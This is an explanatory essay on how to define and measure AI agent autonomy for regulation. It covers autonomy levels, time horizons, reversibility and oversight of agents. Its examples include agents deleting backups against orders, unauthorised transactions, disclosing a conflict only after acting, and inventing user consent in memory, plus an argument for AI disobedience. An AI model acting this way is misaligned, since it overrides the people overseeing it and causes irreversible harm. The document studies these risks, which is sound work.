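The best-developed existing proposal, by Feng and colleagues, grades an agent's design on five levels of autonomy, defined by what is left for the user to do. The final column below adds where the last human intervention would normally fall if the user is a person.

| Level and user's role | What the user does | Control the user keeps | Last human intervention |
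|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Plans the work and calls on the agent for help | Full control of the work | Moments before |
| 2. Collaborator | Shares planning and tasks with the agent | Can edit its work or take over at any time | The latest edit or handover |
| 3. Consultant | Gives feedback and preferences | Can pause it and request changes, but perhaps not take over | The latest feedback |
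| 4. Approver | Removes obstacles, supplies passwords, signs off on consequential actions | Can approve or reject | The latest approval, perhaps of something else |
| 5. Observer | Watches the activity logs | An emergency off-switch | The original request |

Feng and colleagues keep the model, tools and request the same to show that the level of autonomy is a design choice. In their example, the user wants help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. A level 1 agent suggests search terms while the user does the research. At level 2, the user edits the agent's draft plan and does some of the tasks. A level 3 agent does most of the work but asks which literature to explore further. A level 4 agent picks a format for the report and asks only for a yes or no, and a level 5 agent simply delivers the finished report.

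The levels describe how an agent is meant to behave, whereas the gap describes a particular action. A level 4 agent that meets no obstacle for three days has a three-day gap, while one that meets an obstacle every ten minutes has almost no gap. In the cloud-bill example, the manager was a consultant when reviewing the plan on Monday, but by Thursday was at most an observer, and was not watching the agent.

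Products also move between levels, so assigning each one a single level would misdescribe many of them. Staufer and colleagues placed chat assistants at levels 1 to 3 and browser agents at levels 4 and 5. Business platforms that offer AI help with designing an agent were at level 1 or 2 during design, but the deployed agents often ran at levels 3 to 5, triggered by a new email or database change, with no human involved in the task. ChatGPT Agent ranged from answering questions at level 1 to acting on websites at level 4 in the same interface, so users might not anticipate which requests would have real consequences.

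A more serious problem for a test of human intervention is that Feng and colleagues allow the "user" to be another AI. This helps engineers describe how the parts of a system work together, but it can entirely hide a gap in accountability. A company could exploit this by making an AI the approver.

One can adapt the levels by following the chain of requests up to a person and grading the whole system by that person's role. A subagent in the cloud-bill example might work at level 2 with its parent while the parent works at level 5 with the manager. For a human-intervention test, the deletion belongs at level 5, and *h* is the time of the manager's last intervention, regardless of any later messages between the agents.

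### Certificates and assisted evaluation

Feng and colleagues propose that independent bodies issue autonomy certificates, digital documents that state the highest level at which an agent may operate. The issuer could be a government agency, a nonprofit or a company. The developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", an evidence-based argument that the agent behaves at a given level and no higher. The issuer would run its own private tests, then either grant the certificate or ask for changes. Each certificate would cover one set of technical specifications (such as the model, prompts and tools) and one operating environment. A developer who added a tool for changing databases would need to renew the certificate.

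Certificates might improve on some of the thresholds in AI companies' safety policies. Feng and colleagues point out that a policy might treat an agent that can earn money alone as more dangerous than one that fails without help. If the second agent needs only a simple approval to succeed, the risks are similar in practice. However, a certificate limits an agent's design but not how long the agent goes unsupervised. A user who stops reading approval requests turns a level 4 agent into something close to level 5 without changing its specifications or environment, so nothing would trigger a renewal. It would help if each certificate also limited how long the agent could go unsupervised.

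To work out an agent's level, Feng and colleagues suggest an assisted evaluation, which looks for the least user involvement the agent needs to reach a chosen success rate:

1. The agent attempts a set of tasks alone. If it reaches the required rate, it is at level 5.
2. If it falls short, it tries again with a user who can approve and reject actions, as at level 4.
3. If it still falls short, the user also gives the kind of feedback typical of level 3, and so on down the scale.
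4. The evaluators assign a level from the record of what the user did in the round where the agent succeeded.

Reaching level 1 takes five rounds, so evaluators can save money by starting at the level they expect. The standby user may be an AI, in which case the result is again a poor measure of human involvement.

Unlike ordinary capability tests, the procedure captures the effect of having to wait for approval. A skilled agent that must wait will stall when left alone, so it gets a lower level than its skill would suggest. But a reckless agent that never asks for help and usually fails also gets a low level, because it needs a lot of help to succeed, even though it would act entirely alone in real use. The gap after the last human intervention depends on how much help an agent waits for, not how much it needs.

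*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) has a similar measure that is easier to automate. It calculates the share of tasks an agent completes with at most *k* human interventions per task. With *k* at zero, the agent must work alone, and with no limit on *k*, the score measures only capability. If an agent completes 50% of tasks alone and 90% with unlimited help, the 40-point difference shows how much it depends on people. The interventions are approvals for actions that might break a security policy, so an agent can become more autonomous and reduce risk by finding a plan with fewer such actions. However, the method assumes that the human would approve every request, so it measures how often an agent must ask but not the quality of the human's answers.

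### Inspecting the code

Testing an agent's autonomy by running it costs money and can do harm. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) read the code instead. They studied applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for agent systems, and scored five attributes as lower, middle or higher autonomy. The two impact attributes are which actions the system can take and how far its environment confines it. The three oversight attributes are how the agents' interactions are organised, whether they consult a human, and how visible their work is.

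Much of the scoring depends on particular settings, such as AutoGen's setting for human input, which can be "always", "terminate" or "never". Three researchers scored ten applications. Seven got the highest autonomy score for human involvement, and eight got the highest for actions, usually because they could run arbitrary code. The raters' agreement was 0.64 overall but only 0.30 for actions, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement on actions was low partly because developers can add tools that are hard to spot in a review of the framework's settings.

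An agent's settings may not show whether a human actually intervenes. An agent set to "always" asks for human input after every step, but it may carry on after a delay if the developer has supplied an automatic reply. Two of the applications, Dream Team and GraphRAG, each had one subagent that required a human, while the subagents doing the work ran without one. But Dream Team got the highest autonomy score for human involvement and GraphRAG got the lowest.

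Feng and colleagues object that code inspection does not capture how users and agents interact. Cihon and colleagues largely concede this, listing unexpected behaviour and real-time responses to users among the things their method misses. Code inspection cannot find *h* for any action, because code shows where a person could intervene, not when anyone did. It can sometimes find the longest gap the software permits, and can do so before the agent acts. Cihon and colleagues also found that developers mostly kept AutoGen's default oversight settings. Requiring frameworks to ship with safe defaults could therefore affect many applications at once.

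### The argument against full autonomy

Everyone discussed so far wants to measure autonomy, but *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) argues against developing agents at the top of the scale. It defines fully autonomous agents as "systems capable of writing and executing their own code beyond predefined constraints". Its scale runs from a model with no effect on what a program does next, through models that choose a path, a tool or a series of steps, to a model that creates and runs new code. People gradually lose control to the system along the scale, and at the top the system has full control.

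Mitchell and colleagues start from a review of 14 values, including accuracy, privacy, safety and equity. More autonomy can bring benefits such as efficiency, but it also increases the risks to safety, security and privacy. They think the last step, to an agent that writes its own code, is especially dangerous. At lower levels, developers control the code an agent can use and can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes its own code may find a way round limits that nobody thought to strengthen. They see no clear benefit from full autonomy that would outweigh this risk, and they think semi-autonomous systems offer a better balance. They also cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America and only human cross-checking between warning systems revealed the error.

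Mitchell and colleagues' definition picks out different cases from the last-intervention test because it depends on whether an agent is capable of escaping control rather than whether people have left it alone. Coding agents routinely write and run new code, but the command-line agents in Staufer and colleagues' index asked for confirmation before sensitive steps such as editing files and executing commands. Whether they are "fully autonomous" depends on how much weight one gives the words "beyond predefined constraints". The cloud-bill subagent could have deleted the backup with an ordinary storage tool. In that case it would count as semi-autonomous under the definition, even though no person had made an informed decision for more than 65 hours.

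Feng and colleagues agree that the risks of a level 5 agent may outweigh the benefits in most cases, but they describe two exceptions. The first is an agent in a closed environment, where its actions cannot affect the outside world. This exception barely conflicts with Mitchell and colleagues' position, because a closed environment is a predefined constraint, and an agent that stays inside it is not fully autonomous in their sense. The second is work so complex that human involvement would introduce errors the agent would have avoided. This is the best reply, because it challenges the assumption that keeping a person in control makes the outcome safer. The false alarm does not settle whether that assumption is right, because the people who caught it had independent evidence to check, and a person without such evidence might not have helped.

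Still, the reply supports reducing human involvement in particular tasks, but it doesn't support building an agent that nobody can constrain. An agent can do a complex analysis without interruption and still be unable to rewrite its own limits. Mitchell and colleagues have the better case on the narrow question of whether to build agents with no enforceable constraints.

In *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, Mirsky (2025) argues that AI systems should be able to override an instruction that conflicts with a standing goal such as keeping someone safe, just as a guide dog refuses an order to step into traffic. The agent would work out what the person is trying to achieve, check the plan for conflicts, and then propose an alternative, ask for clarification or, if necessary, refuse.

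The gap can mismeasure autonomy when an agent is able to overrule people. Suppose the manager had typed "leave the backups alone" at 02:59 on Thursday and the subagent had deleted one anyway a minute later. On the last-input reading, the gap would be one minute, so this would count as the least autonomous deletion in any version of the example, even though the agent had disobeyed a direct order. The last-decision reading avoids this because a decision to forbid an action does not cover it. A usable definition therefore has to count an intervention only towards actions that the person's decision allowed.

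## Defining autonomy by the length of task an agent can complete

On this definition, an agent is more autonomous the longer the task it can finish without help. Evaluators give the model increasingly long tasks and find the length at which it succeeds half the time. They can do this before a government decides whether a company may release the model. The distance between an action and the last human intervention can't be measured until the agent has acted, which is too late for that decision.

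Defining autonomy by task length has some intuitive appeal. An assistant who gets stuck every five minutes isn't really working independently, even if nobody is supervising. An incapable agent left alone for a week would count as highly autonomous under the last-intervention definition, but not under one based on task length.

Task length also puts very different models on one scale. Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the best-known version of this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They put GPT-2, from 2019, at two seconds and o3, from 2025, at 110 minutes, with task length doubling roughly every seven months in between. A regulator could use such figures, which none of the other three tests provides, to compare a new model with its competitors or to anticipate when models will reach a dangerous level.

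### How METR finds the 50% point

METR reports a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled human takes to complete the task.

METR measures a task's length by how long people take to complete it. Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, ranging from a few seconds (picking out which of four files is a shell script) to eight hours or more (rewriting a trading simulator to run about 30 times faster). They paid professionals with about five years' experience to attempt most of the tasks and timed them, recording more than 800 attempts that totaled 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. Where the researchers had no usable human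 time, they estimated one.

Each model then attempted each task about eight times, with software tools and no human help, and METR marked every attempt as a pass or a fail. For tasks that produce a score, METR sets a pass mark at roughly human level. Staff also look for runs in which the model cheated the scoring.

The last step is to fit a curve to the results. Success falls as tasks get longer, and METR assumes that it falls along a logistic curve, an S-shape, when plotted against the logarithm of task length. Let $H$ be the model's 50% time horizon, $L$ the length of a task and $p$ the chance that the model completes it. With the terms slightly rearranged, METR's formula is

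$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (L/H)^{\beta}}$$

where $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A computer finds the $H$ and $\beta$ that best match the passes and fails, giving less weight to each task that has many near-copies in the set.

Take an invented model with $H$ = 8 hours and $\beta$ = 1. On a two-hour task, $L/H$ is 1/4, so the model succeeds 80% of the time. On an eight-hour task it succeeds 50% of the time, and on a 32-hour task 20%. To find the horizon at some other level of reliability, one solves the formula for $L$, as METR (2026) did in a note on its modelling assumptions:

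$$L = H\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

For $p$ = 0.8 this gives back the two hours. For $p$ = 0.99 it gives just under five minutes.

### A 40-hour limit

On 20 November 2026, METR published measurements on a harder set of tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months.

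Suppose a legislature decides that an agent is autonomous enough to need a licence once it can complete tasks of 40 hours, a working week. Going from 27 hours to 40 takes log₂(40/27) ≈ 0.57 doublings, or about two months at 3.6 months per doubling. Models would reach that limit in late January 2027, long before most legislatures could finish debating the bill. The table also gives the wait for higher limits, with the older seven-month doubling time for comparison.

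| Limit | Wait if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months | Wait if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 40 hours (a working week) | 2 months | 4 months |
| 80 hours (two weeks) | 6 months | 11 months |
| 167 hours (a month) | 9 months | 18 months |
| 2,000 hours (a year) | 22 months | 43 months |

The horizon currently grows about tenfold a year, so a legislature that raised its limit tenfold would gain only one more year. In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues extrapolated their trend and expected the horizon to reach one working month between mid-2028 and mid-2031. On the newer trend, it would reach one working month around September 2027.

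AI agents may already have passed the 40-hour limit. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. METR's figure of 27 hours is the better one to use, but a limit will be awkward to enforce if the date it was crossed depends on which summary one reads.

A law could keep up with the trend by having an agency revise the number every few months, or by tying it to the best model of the previous year. But the limit would then cover whichever models are newest, whether or not they act alone.

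### Difficulty and independence

This definition depends on reading METR's time horizon as the length of time an agent can act autonomously. METR rejects that reading in the first FAQ answer in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, explaining that the time horizon measures how difficult a task is, using human time as the unit.

The time a task takes a person can be longer or shorter than the time an agent spends running. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a 27-hour task might occupy one for an afternoon. How long agents work between human inputs in practice is a separate quantity, called turn duration. An agent can also run for a month on work that is never difficult. METR says that solving 1,000 one-hour maths problems in a row would be a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because the work splits so easily into independent pieces.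 Much of the hourly work in the cloud-bill example is probably like this.

A long run can even be a sign that the agent is performing poorly. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that repeated failures can turn a twenty-operation job into an eighty-operation one.

The time horizon also doesn't depend on whether anyone is watching the agent. The cloud-bill agent had the same horizon on Monday at 09:20, when the manager was reading its plan, as on Thursday at 03:00, when the manager was presumably asleep. It would have had the same horizon if the company had made it ask before every deletion. The horizon is measured on a model in a test harness, so it doesn't capture human involvement, which depends on how somebody has set the agent up and what they do afterwards.

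Task length also doesn't measure harm. The worst thing the cloud-bill agent did was delete a backup, which takes a skilled person perhaps a minute. GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes, so this was well within the reach of a model from 2023. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a run of 98 actions in 22 minutes. Only two mattered, because only those two changed anything outside the agent, and both were easy. The agent renamed an account and sent a message to the wrong person.

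I think the length of task an agent can complete still limits the harm it can do unattended when that harm requires many dependent steps to go well. A model that loses track of its task after ten minutes will not carry out a month-long fraud, however long people ignore it. This is a good reason to measure task length.

A short task horizon does not protect against simple harms, because an agent can cause them with one bad step that it has permission to take. In the terms of Zheng and colleagues at ExxonMobil, the horizon describes an employee who could do the job alone, but it doesn't show whether that employee still needs approval.

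### How firm the hours are

Even as a measure of capability, a time horizon is less solid than it appears. It is usually the length of task that a model completes half the time, which is a low standard. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80% reliability were four to six times shorter, and *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) likewise puts them at about a quarter of the 50% horizon. If that still holds, a model with a 27-hour horizon at 50% reliability has a horizon of between four and a half and seven hours at 80%. METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more tasks, and very short ones.

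The success rate a rule should use depends on the danger it addresses. Someone using an agent to break into networks can try again after a failure, so a 50% success rate is enough. A company that lets an agent work unsupervised on its accounts needs a rate much closer to 99%. The 50% figure is an average across tasks, and the chance of success on each task can be very different. When METR looked at GPT-5 on tasks near its horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and varied on the rest.

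The choice of tasks greatly affects the estimated time horizon. When METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, mostly because of the new tasks and chance variation. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours on the full set but only 7 hours 11 minutes on the tasks METR had kept private. Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 95% confidence interval for that model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. A regulator with a 40-hour limit could not have told whether the model exceeded it.

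"Skilled human" also needs to be defined. On a small set of METR's own programming tasks, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. A task that takes a contractor 40 hours might therefore take a maintainer between two and eight. METR's timings are closer to the contractor's, since its testers start each task with little background. If a statute said only "40 hours of skilled human work", companies would have an incentive to measure tasks by the faster person's time.

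Estimates of how fast time horizons are growing are more robust than estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. These results are much more reassuring for forecasting than for setting a limit, because a limit applies to the horizon itself.

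Task length is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They do not dispute the exponential growth in time horizons, but they recommend rechecking the relationship between human time and difficulty whenever evaluators add longer tasks.

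Most of METR's tasks have answers that a computer can check, but a lot of work doesn't. The November tests included some judgment tasks, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations that models designed for them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) calculates that 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times as long as OpenAI finds in its own work and 41 times as long as Google finds. These comparisons mix different jobs and scoring methods, so they don't show that METR mismeasured its tasks. But they suggest that one model can have a horizon of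 days in one kind of work and an hour or less in another, so a legal limit would have to specify which kind of work counts.

Measurement is also getting harder as models improve. In May 2026 METR warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had, which would have made a 40-hour limit unenforceable that spring. Longer tasks would help, but each attempt at a 40-hour task takes a professional a week, and some attempts fail. In the 228-task set, METR had human timings for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest.

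### Autonomy thresholds in company safety policies

AI companies use capability thresholds to decide when a model needs stronger precautions, and some of these thresholds concern work the model can do alone. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 included a checkpoint for models that could carry out a wide range of software tasks lasting two to eight hours. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 used a job instead of a duration. A model reached the "high" level for self-improvement if it helped each researcher as much as a capable mid-career research engineer would.

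In March 2026, only seventeen months after Anthropic set its checkpoint, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks of about 12 hours, above the top of the checkpoint's range.

The version of Anthropic's policy that took effect in July 2026 has a different kind of threshold, with two conditions (Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Anthropic must observe or expect AI capabilities to be improving at twice the fastest rate they sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and the speed-up must plausibly come from AI automating that research rather than from, say, more computing power. Cotra, who works at METR but not on its assessment of Anthropic, judged in early November that the company had already met the threshold. Anthropic said in an amended securities filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected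 from future models.

This threshold measures a result, so a faster trend does not make it obsolete as it would a threshold set in hours. But outsiders can hardly check it. Anthropic gave the evaluators unusual access for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. A time horizon has faults, but an outside body can measure it on any public model.

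Evaluators also use capability trends to judge risks in advance. When METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it extrapolated from past improvement and extended its conclusions to models from the following six months, provided that nothing broke the trend. With a doubling every 3.6 months, horizons more than triple in six months, so such an assessment now has to account for a much larger increase than it once did.

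Tests like METR's, in which the model works entirely alone, are open to Feng and colleagues' objection that needing one simple approval hardly makes an agent safer. Suppose a model completes 40% of 40-hour tasks without help, and half of its failures come at a point where a single "yes" or a password would have let it finish. It would fall below a 40-hour limit when tested alone, even though it would succeed 70% of the time with that one input from a person. Something similar happened with the agent that Gomez and colleagues tested on quantum devices, which missed a superconductor until its operator sent one message.

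A person who must approve an agent's actions can prevent accidents by refusing, provided they check what they are approving. This does not prevent misuse, because someone who wants a fraud or break-in to succeed will approve every step. A company that sets a threshold for misuse should therefore test its models with a cooperative human available to help, and treat the score a model gets alone as the lowest estimate of what it can do.

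## Defining autonomy by whether actions can be undone

If autonomy is defined by reversibility, an agent acts autonomously to the extent that nobody can undo what it does, because people then lose their chance to correct it. This definition covers the cloud-bill agent's most damaging action, which a definition based on task length would miss because the action took about a minute.

Few people who supervise long-running agents read every tool call. They look at the results later and fix whatever went wrong. If an agent reorganises files on Monday night, a manager who dislikes the result on Tuesday can restore the old version and has lost little by being asleep. If the agent spent the night emailing customers, Tuesday's review comes too late to stop the emails. The last fully useful intervention is therefore the last one before the first irreversible step. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) adds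 that an early irreversible step narrows the corrections available for the rest of the run, so its consequences include much of what follows.

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) describes formally what happens when a user changes the request while the agent is working. If the agent can exactly undo everything it has done, it can adapt with little difficulty. If it has taken a conflicting action that it can only compensate for, somebody has to bear the burden of compensating. If the conflicting action is irreversible, no plan can fully satisfy the new request. The proof follows almost directly from the definitions, so the result is more a clear statement than a discovery. But it is useful for writing rules, because a threshold based on reversibility would not go out of date every few months, as one set in hours would. Even a better model cannot unsend a delivered email.

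### Degrees of reversibility

Whether someone can undo an action is rarely a yes-or-no question. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for an exact undo. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, whoever is responsible for the action must be able to restore it without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed version. A log of the agent's actions may meet the first condition but not the other two.

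When an action can't be undone exactly, people can sometimes compensate for it, for example by cancelling a ticket for a fee. The cost can range from trivial to ruinous, so the assessment has to include it.

Many undo options also expire. *NaSh* (2025), a proposal for a command line run by a language model, would have online services return a note with each response stating how long the caller has to undo the call. A deadline only helps if someone notices the problem in time. If the undo window is $W$, the time until someone notices is $D$ and the repair takes $U$, recovery requires

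$$D + U < W$$

Whether an action can be undone in practice depends partly on how closely people are watching. If a storage company keeps deleted files for seven days, a manager who checks every day can recover a deleted file, but one who checks every month probably cannot.

Whether an action can be undone also depends on what other people have done since. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, then simulated a colleague's later edit to the same file. Restoring the old file erased the colleague's edit in all eight trials. A method that compared the versions and removed only the agent's change kept the colleague's edit when the two edits were in different paragraphs. When they were on the same line, it stopped without changing the file.

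### Ten common tool calls

Waghmare and Sufi sort tool calls into five classes: no effect, restorable, compensable, hard to recover, and irreversible. "Hard to recover" means recovery needs a human, an outside process, or unlimited effort. The table applies these classes to ten common calls, assuming ordinary business settings.

| Tool call | Technical undo | Cost of undoing | Time limit | Who may have acted on it | Class |
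|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a file | None needed | None | None | Nobody | No effect |
| Edit a file under version control | Restore the old version | Seconds | While the history lasts | Colleagues who edited it since | Restorable |
| Save a draft payment | Discard it | Seconds | Until someone releases it | Nobody | Restorable |
| Shut down a cloud server | Restart it | Lost service | While its disk survives | Customers who went elsewhere | Compensable |
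| Book a refundable ticket | Cancel it | A fee | The cancellation deadline | Rarely anyone | Compensable |
| Give a contractor access to a folder | Withdraw access | Checking what they opened | Until they open it | The contractor | Hard to recover |
| Pay a supplier | Ask for the money back | Staff time, perhaps the full sum | Often until the payment settles | The supplier | Hard to recover, or irreversible once settled |
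| Email a customer | Send a correction | Some trust | Until the customer reads it | The customer | Irreversible, but disputed |
| Publish personal data | Take the page down | No clear limit | Until the first download | Anyone with a copy | Irreversible |
| Permanently delete a backup | None, unless another copy exists | The value of the data | None | Staff relying on the backup | Irreversible if it was the only copy |

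Some of these placements are debatable. Waghmare and Sufi would put the server one class higher because they treat every change to a system's availability as hard to recover from.

The sources disagree most about email, and they have different emails in mind. Safin and Balta treat it as reversible in one example, where an agent forwards documents to departments of a public body and staff who receive one by mistake can catch the error. Zhai and colleagues call email compensable because they ask only whether a correction would leave things acceptable to the user. Waghmare and Sufi count any message intended for outsiders as irreversible because nobody can make the recipient forget it. Their classification is the right one for a rule about confidential information.

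People using the same written classes may still disagree about where a tool belongs. Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools, using AI to help draft the ratings, and judged that 115 of the 203 tools that change anything do so irreversibly. Sufi then reviewed a sample that included all 31 tools in the "restorable" class. Only 75 of the 148 new ratings matched the originals, 67 were stricter, and only two tools were rated restorable. Sufi approved most of the new ratings in batches from an AI's suggestions, so they are weak evidence about which ratings are correct. But the differences show how much the ratings depend on assumptions, such as whether an outsider might have seen the change.

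### Measuring the options an action removes

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) explains that classical planning, an older branch of AI, calls an action reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the starting state. That definition covers both an action that can be undone with one click and one that takes a year of reconstruction to undo.

In 2018 Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind proposed a graded measure called relative reachability, which Waghmare and Sufi list among the forerunners of their own work. It penalises an agent for making situations harder to reach than they would have been if the agent had done nothing. Let $s_t$ be the state after the agent acts, $s'_t$ the state if it had done nothing, and $S$ the set of all possible states. The penalty is

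$$d = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S}\max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\ 0\big)$$

where $R(x; s)$ is how easily the agent can get from $x$ to $s$. It equals $\gamma^N$ if the trip takes $N$ steps, with $\gamma$ a little below 1, and zero if no route exists.

In a simple example, a company has one server, which is on or off, and one backup, which exists or doesn't. The agent can turn the server on or off. It can delete the backup but cannot restore it. At the start, the server is on and the backup exists, and $\gamma$ is 0.9.

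| State to reach | After doing nothing | After switching the server off | After deleting the backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server on, backup exists | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Server off, backup exists | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Server on, no backup | 0.9 | 0.81 | 1 |
| Server off, no backup | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| **Penalty** | **0** | **0.0475** | **0.475** |

The deletion gets ten times the penalty of the shutdown because it puts two of the four states permanently out of reach. Comparing the result with doing nothing, instead of with the starting state, also avoids giving the agent a reason to interfere with the company's own clean-up. If the backup was going to expire that night anyway, a comparison with the starting state would penalise the agent for the loss unless it stopped the backup from expiring.

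The measure works in toy environments, but nobody can list every state of a real company. It also gives all states equal weight, so losing a scratch file could count as much as losing the company's accounts unless someone adds weights by hand.

Kang and colleagues have a person write down which tool undoes which, so they don't need to list states. Before the agent changes anything, their program looks for a sequence of undo steps and scores each step from 0 to 1. An exact inverse scores highest, compensation scores lower, and an irreversible effect scores zero. The whole sequence gets the score of its weakest step, and the program blocks the call if that score is below 0.8.

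They tested this on six models doing simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. Average task scores improved in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. A small model, Qwen3-8B, rose from 0.35 to 0.46 on airline tasks, while the larger Qwen3.5-27B fell from 0.38 to 0.17 on retail tasks. The scores measure completed tasks, not prevented harm, so they can't show whether any harm prevented was worth the lost work. Still, an agent that isn't allowed to do anything irreversible will be of limited use to a business, because customers often want irreversible actions.

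### Undo, rollback and staging

Research on agents has mostly neglected how to undo actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, found that only 27 offered any way to roll back changes. Some of those only correct the agent's own stored facts. Undoing an effect on the outside world, such as a payment, is rarer still.

*ChronoMem* (2026), for example, saves a snapshot each time an agent writes to its long-term memory, and users can ask in ordinary language to return to an earlier one. It does not try to undo what the agent did to outside services. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context and working environment together, and keeps a record of the failed attempt so that the agent can learn from it. In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026), the agent itself decides when to go back, then calls a rollback tool and gives a reason. Such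 systems suit work inside a sandbox, because returning to a checkpoint does not reverse outside effects such as a payment that has reached a supplier's bank.

Zhai and colleagues tested rollback when the user changes their mind. In 1,008 runs, DeepSeek-V3 planned events, arranged travel or published reports, and partway through it received a new instruction that contradicted something it had already done. Their method returns to just before the earliest conflicting action, compensates for the actions taken after that point, then continues. It discarded an average of 0.78 completed steps per run, compared with 11.41 for starting again. The quality of the results was about the same, at 3.07 out of 5 for rollback and 3.17 for starting again, while ignoring the new instruction scored 1.99. However, the tools were simulated, and a real hotel may refuse to cancel a booking.

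Another approach is to delay the irreversible step. Safin and Balta call this write staging: the agent writes to a draft, and the official record changes only when someone promotes the draft. If the draft is wrong, they discard it. Staging gives a human a natural place to intervene just before the final step, though that step is no easier to undo. This advantage disappears if the agent can promote its own drafts.

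An undo command can also do less than people expect. Zheng and colleagues contrast saving changes to a code repository, which they call reversible, with sending commands to a chemical plant. Saved changes can usually be undone, but Waghmare and Sufi found that when the agent saved in the middle of combining two versions of the code, the documented undo restored the files and lost the record that a merge was under way. They also closed browser tabs containing half-written text. Reopening the tab recovered text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and text in a richer editor was lost in all three. A list that assigns each tool to a class can't show whether an action can be undone in such cases, because that depends on where the agent is working.

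### Whether models recognise an irreversible step

A model that reliably noticed irreversible steps could stop and ask before taking one. The evidence is improving quickly, but unevenly.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) warns that a request as simple as "clean the folder" can conceal commands that destroy data. OpenAI built a test of whether coding models avoid destructive actions and preserve the user's own edits. GPT-5-Codex scored 0.66 and GPT-5.2-Codex scored 0.76. By April 2026, GPT-5.5 had scored 0.90, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026).

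Undoing mistakes is harder for models than avoiding them. OpenAI also asked models to reverse their own changes after a long run without touching the user's. GPT-5.5 reversed its own changes perfectly in 52% of cases and preserved the user's in 57%, compared with 9% and 18% for GPT-5.2-Codex. A company that relies on an agent to undo its own mistakes is therefore relying on the weaker of the two skills, at least in models of that generation.

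OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests in realistic workplace software, with ambiguous instructions and confusingly similar files. GPT-5.6 Sol took destructive actions in 2.9% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra in none. Unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0% with Sol to 6.8% with Astra, and to 4.3% when Astra was also told when to ask for confirmation. OpenAI designed the tests to provoke mistakes, so everyday rates are probably much lower. Astra avoided destructive actions much more reliably than unauthorised transactions, but a settled payment can be as hard to reverse as a deletion.

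Other tests show how the failures happen. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes three models that read an account balance and then sent a bank transfer without pausing, one of them to a recipient named "IRS Tax Department". In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026), agents had to cancel a record when more than one matched the request. In one version of the test, Qwen3.5-27B mentioned the other match in 63% of the cases where it went ahead, but only after the cancellation had gone through, when the user could no longer prevent it.

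Memory can also make an agent less cautious. In *The Memory Trap* (2026), a user tells an agent to delete a file from a development machine and not to bother asking. The deletion is harmless, but the agent saves a note that covers harmful actions too. It writes that this user prefers action over confirmation, "even for irreversible actions", which the user never said. Without such a note, the agent never behaved unsafely in ten trials of a later, riskier request.

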